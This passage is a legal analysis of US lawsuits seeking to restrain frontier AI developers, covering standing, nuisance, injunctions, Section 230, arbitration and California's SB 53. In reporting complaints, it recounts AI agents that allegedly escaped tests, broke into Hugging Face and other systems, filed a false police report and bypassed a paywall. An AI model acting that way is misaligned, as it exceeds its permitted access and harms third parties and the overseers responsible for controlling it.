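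Otake also agreed with OpenAI that stopping one developer would not remove the risk, because other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though other countries would go on emitting them. Otake said that case was different because Congress had authorised such challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency.

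Her distinction is sound, but Hunt's argument had some merit, since the Supreme Court also said in that case that a remedy can be worthwhile even if it only reduces a danger. His main problem was that he had not identified a harm that OpenAI in particular would cause. An order against OpenAI would do little for someone worried about AI replacing workers in general. An order limited to Hawaii would do even less to prevent a catastrophe, because a computer worm released in Texas would reach Honolulu within minutes.

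OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave some disputes to Congress and the president, for example because judges have no legal standard for resolving them. Otake declined to "wade into" this argument because she was dismissing the case anyway and Hunt might change his complaint. Developers can therefore still raise the argument in other federal cases.

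The judge gave Hunt until 8 October 2025 to rewrite four of his claims. She did not let him revive the public trust claim, because that doctrine binds the state and OpenAI is a private company. She also warned him that because he is a lawyer, he would get none of the leniency judges usually show people without one.

A complaint from someone who has already been harmed would be stronger, but even that plaintiff may not be able to get an order about future conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop asked for an injunction against chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages for the past choking but not the injunction, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. If Hugging Face asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI's tests of hacking agents, it would likewise have to show that the tests were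 likely to harm it again.

### A court of law, not a town hall

Otake quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a May 2024 ruling in which Judge Vince Chhabria of San Francisco dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. Chhabria accepted that the technology might raise "grave concerns for society", but thought the plaintiffs had filled their complaint with policy grievances that federal courts cannot resolve. He reminded them that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The ruling is mainly a warning about how to write a complaint. A plaintiff who describes a specific injury to herself could still mention the risks to humanity, though she would be wise to do so briefly.

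Lawyers had asked for a freeze in the same federal district as early as June 2023, but no judge ordered one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a proposed class action over OpenAI's use of personal data. The plaintiffs wanted the court to halt both access to OpenAI's products and work on them until the company had, among other things, set up an independent council to approve new uses. They also wanted safety measures to prevent the technology "from surpassing human intelligence and harming others".

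### Why plaintiffs go to state courts

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. California's constitution has no case-or-controversy clause, and the state legislature largely decides who may sue under each statute. Under the UCL, California's law against unfair business practices, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. If she has, a judge can issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Because the injunction can cover proposed conduct, it is useful to someone who wants to sue before a model exists.

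Companies often prefer federal court, and can usually move a state-law case there if they and the plaintiffs come from different states. But they can't if any company being sued is based in the state where the plaintiff filed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, so a state-law case filed against them there will probably stay in state court. If the companies moved the case to federal court on other grounds and then objected to the plaintiff's standing, the judge would have to send it back.

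### The November 2026 suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the case for them. One of his co-counsel, Tyler Whitmer, works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in six weeks earlier.

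The nonprofits want a court order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the most advanced one they had on the day of the filing. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The companies could presumably keep selling their existing models.

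Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, explains that the suit makes a single claim under the UCL and uses public nuisance to support it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence)
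- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

The first three are mainly about the future. The groups have more evidence for the last two, because they can point to things AI agents have reportedly already done. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These incidents vary a good deal in seriousness, and none is close to the catastrophe the groups want to prevent.

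The groups take much of their evidence about that catastrophe from the companies' own leaders. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A company generally cannot keep its own executives' statements out of court as hearsay, and these statements make it hard for the company to claim that it was unaware of the danger.

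These statements prove less than the groups need. Altman was talking about AI in general, several months before OpenAI existed. Amodei gave no date, and he was estimating the risk from the whole field, not from Anthropic's next model. A company could agree that the field is dangerous and argue that its own work reduces the danger, for example by keeping less careful rivals from taking the lead. A statement in Anthropic's share registration document, dated two days before the suit, is harder to dismiss. The nonprofits report that Anthropic, in wording that lawyers had presumably checked carefully, warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too costly for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

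The groups want the companies to stop even if they have kept every safety pledge, so they are not trying to enforce one. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes their allegation that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all made the Seoul promise to stop if a model's risks became intolerable. The groups could still cite that promise as evidence that the companies themselves considered stopping a reasonable response.

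Meta declined to comment on the suit, and no defendant had responded in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. There appears to have been no ruling so far. Bot Mutiny also reports a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Some of these companies are also defendants in the first suit, which accuses them of going too fast.

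### Have the nonprofits lost any money?

The nonprofits' best argument for standing is that they have already spent money on this danger. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models could cause, Boston 25 News reports. They attribute that spending to the companies' conduct, so they don't have to prove that a catastrophe is certain to sue.

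The leading case on this kind of loss is *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, which the California Supreme Court decided in July 2023. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members on how to respond. Two lower courts did not count this as a loss, but the Supreme Court did, reasoning that an organisation loses something of value when it has to spend paid staff time on such a threat.

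The court set limits to prevent advocacy groups from suing over whatever they dislike. The organisation must have been pursuing a genuine mission before the dispute, and the company's conduct must threaten that mission. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count.

Public Citizen should pass this test more easily than the Alliance for Secure AI. It has campaigned on many consumer issues since the 1970s, so if it moved staff from drug prices to rogue AI agents, it can show what it gave up. The Alliance exists to work on the dangers of AI, so the companies will argue that responding to an AI incident is its ordinary job and that it has diverted no resources. It would need to show, perhaps from budgets and timesheets, that the incidents forced it to drop a particular project. The case can probably go ahead even if only one of the four has standing.

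The companies will also argue that the doctors' association was reacting to a policy already in force, whereas the nonprofits are mostly reacting to something they fear will happen. A federal judge would accept this argument because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Clapper*. In 2024, in a case about abortion pills, the Supreme Court also said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Neither ruling binds a California judge applying a California statute. But she may well think that the groups' spending on last summer's break-ins gives them standing to sue over break-ins, and hesitate to let them use that spending to stop the development of superintelligence.

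### Is developing a dangerous model a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. Traditional examples are a blocked highway and a factory that fills a town with smoke. California's statute covers anything that is "injurious to health" or obstructs the free use of property, if it affects a considerable number of people. The nonprofits follow this wording closely when they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of computer systems.

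Judges have disagreed about whether makers of dangerous products can be liable for a nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies over lead paint. They or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it could poison children. The companies later settled for $305 million. The Rhode Island Supreme Court had rejected a very similar case in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint by the time it caused harm. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it did not think nuisance law covered the making and selling of lawful products. In November 2024 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also heard Musk's case, allowed school districts to pursue nuisance claims against social media companies, though that ruling came only at the pleading stage.

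The nonprofits are fortunate to be suing in California. The Rhode Island court's point about control is also a weaker defense for most AI developers, because they run their models on their own servers and can switch them off. It is weaker still when agents escape during a developer's own tests, because no customer is involved. The defense would help a company that publishes its model weights, since the company can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

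The lead paint ruling has limits too. The court held the companies liable because they had knowingly promoted a harmful use of their paint, and said merely making and selling it would not have been enough. AI developers do not advertise their models for hacking or making bioweapons. In addition, the plaintiffs were cities and counties, and the lead paint was already on the walls of houses.

Under California's Civil Code, a private plaintiff must also show that a public nuisance is "specially injurious" to her, which roughly means that she has suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Five young women or girls who have sued several AI companies, including Stability AI, for public nuisance among other claims should be able to show this. They allege that people they knew used the companies' models to turn photographs taken when the plaintiffs were minors into sexual abuse material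 (Michigan Public, 2026).

An AI catastrophe that threatens everybody equally is almost the opposite case. This may be one reason the nonprofits sued under the UCL, which usually lets a plaintiff rely on a law she could not enforce directly. The companies will reply that the legislature deliberately limited who may sue over a nuisance, and that plaintiffs should not use the UCL to get around that limit. It isn't clear which side would win.

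### Stopping a nuisance before it starts

Judges can forbid a nuisance before anyone is hurt, but they usually require strong evidence that harm is coming. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company ran a hazardous-waste site above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. It had the permits it needed, and the waste had not yet poisoned anyone. Experts for the village testified that the mine would collapse, the ground would sink, and the chemicals would escape. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste.

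One of the judges, Howard Ryan, wrote separately that the more severe the potential harm, the lower the probability a plaintiff should have to show to get an injunction. That principle would help the nonprofits, but they would still have trouble showing how likely the harm is. The experts in *Wilsonville* could describe how the ground would sink and where the chemicals would go. AI researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and how likely it is, so a judge in an AI case would have much less evidence to rely on.

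### What a judge weighs before granting an injunction

The nonprofits could try to stop development before trial with a preliminary injunction, which requires a separate motion. Hunt filed such a motion with his original complaint but did not renew it when he amended the complaint, so Otake had no motion to decide.

When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which is a court order made before trial, a federal judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether she is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how the order would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money could not make up for it later. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about naval sonar's effect on whales, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of such harm is not enough. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning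 against the harm each side would suffer while waiting for a trial.

Judge Richard Posner expressed this kind of balancing as a formula in 1986. A court should grant the injunction if

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hₚ the harm she will suffer if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and H_d the harm to the defendant if he wrongly grants it. California judges don't use the formula, but it shows what the nonprofits would have to argue.

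Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning and that a freeze lasting until trial would cost the five companies $50 billion. The right-hand side is $45 billion, so the expected harm from refusing the freeze would have to exceed $450 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, its probability before trial would have to be above 4.5%. If the nonprofits had a 50% chance of winning, that threshold would fall to 0.5%.

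If the harm is human extinction, Hₚ has no clear limit, and the formula would justify a freeze even at a probability of one in a billion. Most judges would refuse to order a freeze on those odds. The same reasoning would let anyone who could imagine a terrible enough outcome stop almost any technology, so a judge would want evidence that the probability is substantial before considering how bad the outcome would be.

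Delay also weakens a claim of emergency. In 2026, xAI asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that generate nude images of people, only three days before the law took effect. The judge refused an immediate order because of the delay and later refused a preliminary injunction, citing both the delay and a lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The nonprofits' opponents could ask why a danger that Altman described in 2015 became urgent only in November 2026. A good answer is that agents only recently started breaking into other people's systems.

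They would also need money for a bond. California law requires a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to post one, to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. The judge sets the amount, and even 1% of the $50 billion in the example would be $500 million, far more than most advocacy groups could raise. The judge can excuse a plaintiff who can't afford a bond, but might be reluctant to when so much money is at stake.

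### Who would supervise a freeze?

If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to write an order that told the companies exactly what they could not do, since breaking it would be contempt of court. The phrase "more capable than the most advanced system" of 12 November 2026 is unclear, because a new model might be better than the old one at medical diagnosis but worse at programming, or a company might make an old model more useful by giving it better software tools without retraining it. The judge would have to choose tests for comparing systems, and the companies would know which tests they were. The ban on AI conducting research by itself has a similar problem, because engineers already use AI to write code and would argue about how much human involvement means the AI is not working by itself.

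Phil Aroneanu, who founded the Irreplaceable Education Fund, seems to recognise the difficulty. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports his view that a halt must define which work has to stop and how to verify that it has stopped. He thinks this requires government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work. A trial judge in San Francisco has no inspectors, and the companies will probably quote Aroneanu to argue that the groups should have gone to Congress. He answers that the groups want action from both Congress and the courts, and that people need the courts to protect them in the meantime.

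Courts have supervised technology companies before. After the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a federal judge oversaw the company's compliance with the resulting order from 2002 to 2011, with help from three experts who could examine its source code. A California judge could appoint similar experts. But Microsoft had agreed to most of the order's terms in a settlement, and they required it to share technical information about existing products. The AI companies would be fighting an order about systems that nobody has built yet.

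California judges can also refuse an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if it would require them to decide complicated policy questions or be too burdensome to supervise. In 2007 an appeals court relied on this rule when it refused to oversee staffing levels in nursing homes, which it thought the state health department could do better. That case at least involved a statute that set a minimum number of nursing hours, whereas no statute sets a maximum capability for an AI model.

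A narrower order would be much easier to defend. For example, the judge could forbid the companies from testing hacking agents on computers connected to the internet, or require them to report every escape within 24 hours. An expert could check compliance, and the order would fit the evidence of past break-ins. But it would fall far short of the freeze the groups want.

### The Dutch case against Shell

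A Dutch case shows how far a court might go with more generous rules on standing. Dutch law lets an association sue to protect interests that many people share, without showing that it has lost anything itself. The environmental group Milieudefensie and several others used this right to sue the oil company Shell over its contribution to climate change. In May 2021, a court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030.

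An appeals court overturned the order on 12 November 2024. It agreed that Shell owed people in the Netherlands a duty of care to limit its emissions, even where no statute set a figure. But it found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual oil company should cut its emissions. It also doubted that forcing Shell to sell less fuel would help, because other companies would sell it instead. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

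The same objections apply to AI at least as strongly. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes but still could not agree on one company's share, and AI researchers have no agreed unit of dangerous capability. If five American developers stopped, others in the United States and China could continue. The nonprofits' case is somewhat stronger on this point, however, because they have sued most of the leading American companies at once.

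Shell's own promises also affected the result. The company had already pledged to halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030, compared with 2016, and was making good progress. The appeals court saw no sign that Shell was about to breach its duty on those emissions, so it had no reason to order a reduction. An AI developer could use a safety pledge in the same way, to show that it is already doing what the plaintiffs want, unless it had just withdrawn the pledge.

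## Which defences apply whatever the legal theory?

A plaintiff who proves every element of her claim may still lose to a defence that has little to do with whether the developer kept its pledge. Developers can invoke Section 230, the First Amendment, their user agreements, and federal pre-emption (the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law). None of these defeats every kind of claim. The user agreement is probably the most serious obstacle for an ordinary customer, but it usually doesn't bind an injured third party.

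### Section 230 and broken promises

In 1995 a New York judge treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libellous message because Prodigy had removed other messages as offensive. The ruling left services that moderated messages at greater legal risk than services that didn't. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Under the usual test, from the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2009), Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an online service, the plaintiff is trying to hold it responsible as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else.

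A promise can take a claim outside the second part of that test. After the Yahoo executive's phone call, Cecilia Barnes stopped trying to get the fake profiles removed, and about two months later she had heard nothing more. The court held that Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had carelessly failed to remove them, because removing content is something publishers do. But she could sue over the promise, even though both claims concerned the same failure, because Yahoo's duty to keep its word came from the promise and not from its role as a publisher.

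In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Nelson applied this reasoning to a company's standard terms. Two Facebook users had bought goods through fraudulent advertisements. Meta had promised in its terms to act against such content, but the users alleged that it told staff to ignore violations because the advertisements earned it billions of dollars. Nelson asked where each duty came from and whether it would oblige Meta to monitor other people's content. He let the contract claims continue and blocked the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. He did not apply the second question to the contract claims, although Meta could hardly combat fraudulent advertisements without looking at them.

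Two months later, *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc* (Siler, 2024) dealt with an anonymous messaging app for teenagers. YOLO told new users that it would ban bullies and reveal their identities. According to the plaintiffs, it had at most ten staff for ten million active users and never carried out the threat. Carson Bride, one of the teenagers who received abusive messages, died by suicide. Judge Siler let the misrepresentation claims go forward, writing that Section 230 does not immunize internet companies "from breaking their promises".

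The dating app Grindr won a similar case the following year. A 15-year-old who had said he was an adult alleged that four men he met through the app raped him. He relied on Grindr's statement that it had designed the app to create a "safe and secure environment for its users". In *Doe v. Grindr Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2025) treated the statement as a description of Grindr's moderation policy, which Section 230 protects, and added that it was too general to enforce anyway.

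| Case | What the company said | Claims that escaped Section 230 | Claims it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barnes* | An executive would pass on the request to remove fake profiles | Promissory estoppel | Negligent undertaking |
| *Calise* | Meta would take appropriate action against harmful conduct | Contract, good faith | Negligence, unjust enrichment, UCL |
| *Bride* | YOLO would ban and unmask bullies | Misrepresentation | Product liability, negligence |
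| *Grindr* | The app offered a safe and secure environment | None | Product liability, negligence, misrepresentation |

A developer's statement that outside experts test every model is closer to the promises in the first three cases, and "We build safe AI" is closer to Grindr's. *Calise* does not rule out every UCL claim. The users in that case based their UCL claims on other people's advertisements, whereas a customer misled by the developer's own statement has a claim more like the one in *Bride*.

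A claim that gets past Section 230 can still fail. In May 2026 the trial judge dismissed the case against YOLO, even though the company had stopped defending itself. He thought terms such as "inappropriate usage" were too subjective, and that YOLO had been threatening bullies, not making promises to their victims. He contrasted YOLO's statements with a claim like "this moisturizer is oil-free". Goldman (2026) argues in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* that the appeal ruling gave the plaintiffs false hope, since the statements were never enforceable promises. He may be right about YOLO, but a broader immunity would also have protected a company that made a clear promise and lied. An AI developer's statement that "outside experts test every model" is much like the moisturizer claim, while "we apply adequate safeguards" is subjective in the same way as YOLO's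 wording.

In September 2025, however, another trial judge let the Facebook users sue over Meta's promise to "take appropriate action", which is hardly more definite than what YOLO said. The following January he authorised Meta to ask for an immediate appeal, according to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*.

As Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, California's state courts have applied Section 230 to many contract claims. They don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of this federal statute, so a plaintiff who chooses state court for its looser standing rules may lose the benefit of *Calise* and *Bride*.

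In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened the defence in another way by ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the statute's main benefit was ending bad cases early. Judges can still dismiss a case under Section 230, but a company that loses its motion to dismiss will usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal.

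### Is a model's output someone else's content?

Section 230 concerns content that other people post, and most safety pledges have nothing to do with that. It gives no obvious help to a developer that skipped a promised test, let thieves copy its model weights, or lost control of an agent that broke into another company's servers. The defence becomes relevant when something a model wrote caused the harm.

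Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, and there still appears to be no appeal ruling on a chatbot's own answers. The statute's wording favours plaintiffs. It protects a company only from liability for information supplied by another "information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. A developer trains the model that writes the answer, so the developer seems at least partly responsible for creating it. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect chatbots' output.

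A developer has a better argument if its model merely repeated a passage from a website, or if a user tricked it into writing something illegal. Reason quotes Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a company loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a 2026 case about fraudulent advertisements in which a judge let negligence and other claims proceed because Meta had allegedly helped to create the advertisements. By contrast, a federal judge in California found in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. If helping with an advertiser's wording can make a company partly responsible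 for it, writing a whole answer very probably does too.

Section 230 has not played a central role in the injury suits against AI developers so far, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner in *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. The firm adds that Sam Altman appeared to distance companies like his from broad reliance on the statute when he testified to the Senate in 2023.

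### Free speech

If a model's answers are not someone else's content, the developer may argue that they are its own speech. An award of damages is an act of government, so the First Amendment can limit it. In the leading precedent, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* picked and ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of such suits could discourage people from sharing ideas.

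FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, an article by a free-speech group, applies this reasoning to chatbots. It cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and warns that broad liability would make developers restrict answers people find useful, such as which cleaning chemicals to use. The concern is reasonable for general information, but Putnam had only published the mushroom book, and a developer resembles the book's authors at least as much as its publisher. Courts have not settled whether the output is speech at all. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that it was. FIRE accepts that an agent that acts in the world may raise different questions from a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom.

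The First Amendment gives much less protection to a company's statements about itself. In 2025 the trial court in the YOLO case ruled that it did not cover the company's descriptions of its own moderation practices (Goldman, 2025, *First Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*). That ruling is consistent with the California Supreme Court's decision to treat Nike's factual claims about its factories as commercial speech. But in March 2026 the YOLO court raised the concern that if YOLO had read a message and decided that it didn't break the rules, a court that overruled the decision might be interfering with protected editorial judgment.

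The wording of a pledge therefore affects how far a developer can rely on a free-speech defence. A judge doesn't need to evaluate a model's answers to decide whether outside experts tested it. But if the developer promised that its model would never give harmful medical advice, the judge would have to decide which answers were harmful, and the developer would have a stronger free-speech argument.

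Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains why a company could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. Some lawyers had assumed that a company which lost Section 230 protection because the content was its own would at least gain First Amendment protection. But in August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds, reasoning that the platforms' algorithms mostly reflected users' preferences back at them and did not express the platforms' own views. Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI avoided this risk when a radio host sued it over a false ChatGPT story linking him to embezzlement. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230, and won under ordinary defamation law by arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as fact.

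### What the user agreed to

Under its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI required American users to take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, unless they opted out within 30 days of opening an account. The terms also prohibited class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law generally requires courts to enforce such clauses, even where a state considers them unfair. A subscriber who overpaid by $24 for an untested model is unlikely to bring an arbitration claim alone. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 sent disputes to courts in San Francisco instead, so the Claude Max subscribers could bring a proposed class action over their usage limits.

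Customers can sometimes put pressure on a company that requires arbitration by filing thousands of claims at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash, a food delivery company, to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers one by one, at a cost of more than $9 million in fees. OpenAI's terms reduced this risk by grouping similar claims into batches of up to 50.

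California's Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a contract cannot take away a customer's right to seek an injunction that protects the general public. A subscriber who has lost money can therefore ask for an order to stop a false statement about safety testing, even if she has to arbitrate her claim for a refund.

Developers can also invoke a cap on damages, such as OpenAI's limit of $100 or a year's fees. The judge in the Facebook case refused to apply Meta's cap because it was so low that nobody would bother to enforce the agreement, but other judges may apply such caps. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot limit its liability for deliberately injuring someone, but generally can for a simple breach of contract. A cap is therefore most likely to protect a developer in a contract suit over a pledge.

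None of these terms binds people who never accepted them. A patient harmed when criminals attack her hospital can go to court, ask for full damages and join a class action, and so can a shareholder suing over a prospectus. The main exception is an outsider who sues to enforce someone else's contract as a third-party beneficiary, because courts generally hold her to its arbitration clause too. In California, a child who signed up can usually cancel the agreement, and her parents may not have agreed to anything.

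### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides state law if Congress says so, if Congress has left no room for state law in a field, or if state law conflicts with a federal statute or valid regulation. Most claims over safety pledges rest on state law, so a broad federal AI statute could block many of them.

Congress appears not to have passed a law that overrides state-law claims against AI developers. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, which AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) discusses in arguing for national standards, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Even the moratorium would have exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable systems. A plaintiff suing OpenAI in Hawaii then argued that Congress had deliberately left AI to the states, according to Mealey's' *Woman Claiming OpenAI Abandoned Safety Efforts Says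 Congress Left AI To States* (2025). Her argument goes a little too far, because rejecting one proposal does not settle how to read every other federal statute.

In December 2025 the Trump administration also issued Executive Order 14365, which told officials to draft a law that would override state AI rules. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that a developer could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model away from accurate answers, even to comply with a state law. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC thinks federal law may override state laws that require such steering, but the statement itself overrides nothing. An executive order cannot cancel a state's contract or negligence law, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* makes the same point about the December order. The White House Accord created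 no law, so it does not help developers either.

A future statute could block more lawsuits, depending on its wording. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injured patients' negligence suits. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), frequent flyers sued over changes to their mileage benefits. The Court held that the federal airline statute blocked their consumer-fraud claims but not their contract claims, because the airline had taken on the contractual duties itself. If Congress passed a similar statute for AI, a hospital that had written a safety framework into its contract might still be able to sue, while a subscriber with a false-advertising claim might not.

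### Getting the evidence

A plaintiff whose case survives these defences still has to prove what happened inside the company. Her discovery requests must be proportionate to what is at stake. If she alleges that a developer skipped a test, she would ask for the test logs, the budget, the approval for release and any messages in which engineers discussed the deadline. She could also question the person who approved the release under oath. Arbitrators usually allow much less discovery than courts do.

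Judges have ordered AI developers to disclose a great deal. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give newspapers that were suing it over copyright 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that this would invade its users' privacy.

A developer can't withhold a document just because it contains trade secrets. The judge will usually issue a protective order, which may let only the plaintiff's lawyers and experts see the document. The order might also require an expert to examine the model on the developer's own computers. These limits protect the company's secrets and, for tests involving biological weapons, also keep dangerous information private. But the public may never learn what the documents contained, and the next plaintiff may have to request them again.

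Legal privilege is stronger. It covers confidential communications with lawyers made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects most material prepared for a lawsuit. A developer might therefore ask its law firm to commission the investigation after an accident, but this doesn't always work. After a hacker stole data from the bank Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired a security company to report on the breach. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because it would have needed a similar one even if nobody had sued. Privilege also doesn't protect the underlying facts. An engineer who knows that nobody ran a test must say so when asked under oath, even if she has also told the company's lawyer.

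Published documents help most at the start, when the plaintiff has no right to the company's files. The Facebook users based their complaint partly on press investigations and internal documents. Someone suing a developer can also use the system card, a report of tests and results that many developers publish with a new model. If the developer's framework requires a ransomware test and the card does not mention one, the plaintiff can allege a specific omission. This wouldn't prove that the developer skipped the test, because it may have run the test without publishing the result. It is easier to prove that a card was late. For example, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model card about three weeks later.

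Accident reports can be even more useful to a plaintiff, who can generally use a company's own account against it. The rule that keeps later safety improvements out of a negligence trial does not always cover the investigation that led to them. If a developer reports that its agents escaped because staff had left a network connection open, the plaintiff may be able to show the jury that statement, though probably not the safeguard the developer then installed.

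Sometimes the developer has no record of a test. If it normally logs its tests, the plaintiff can ask the jury to infer that this one never took place. If the developer deleted the log after a lawsuit became likely, the consequences depend on its reason for doing so. A federal judge who finds that it meant to deprive the plaintiff of the evidence can tell the jurors to assume that the log would have hurt the developer's case.

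## Do the new AI laws make safety frameworks binding, and who may enforce them?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but only the state attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't. Private plaintiffs may still be able to use a breach as the basis of an unfair-competition claim or as proof of negligence. No court appears to have ruled on either use.

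A law of this kind requires each company to write and publish its own safety rules and then obey them, as California already does with websites' privacy policies. Nobody has to show that they accepted an offer, gave something in return for the promise or relied on it, which are the requirements that defeat most contract claims over a pledge. The dispute is about what the company's document required and whether the company did it.

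### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would take almost four months to perform that many. The statute requires a framework only from large developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

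SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law doesn't set those thresholds or require any particular test.

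SB 53 also limits what the framework must cover to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A pledge about how a chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers would therefore normally fall outside SB 53, even if the developer published it in the same document as the framework.

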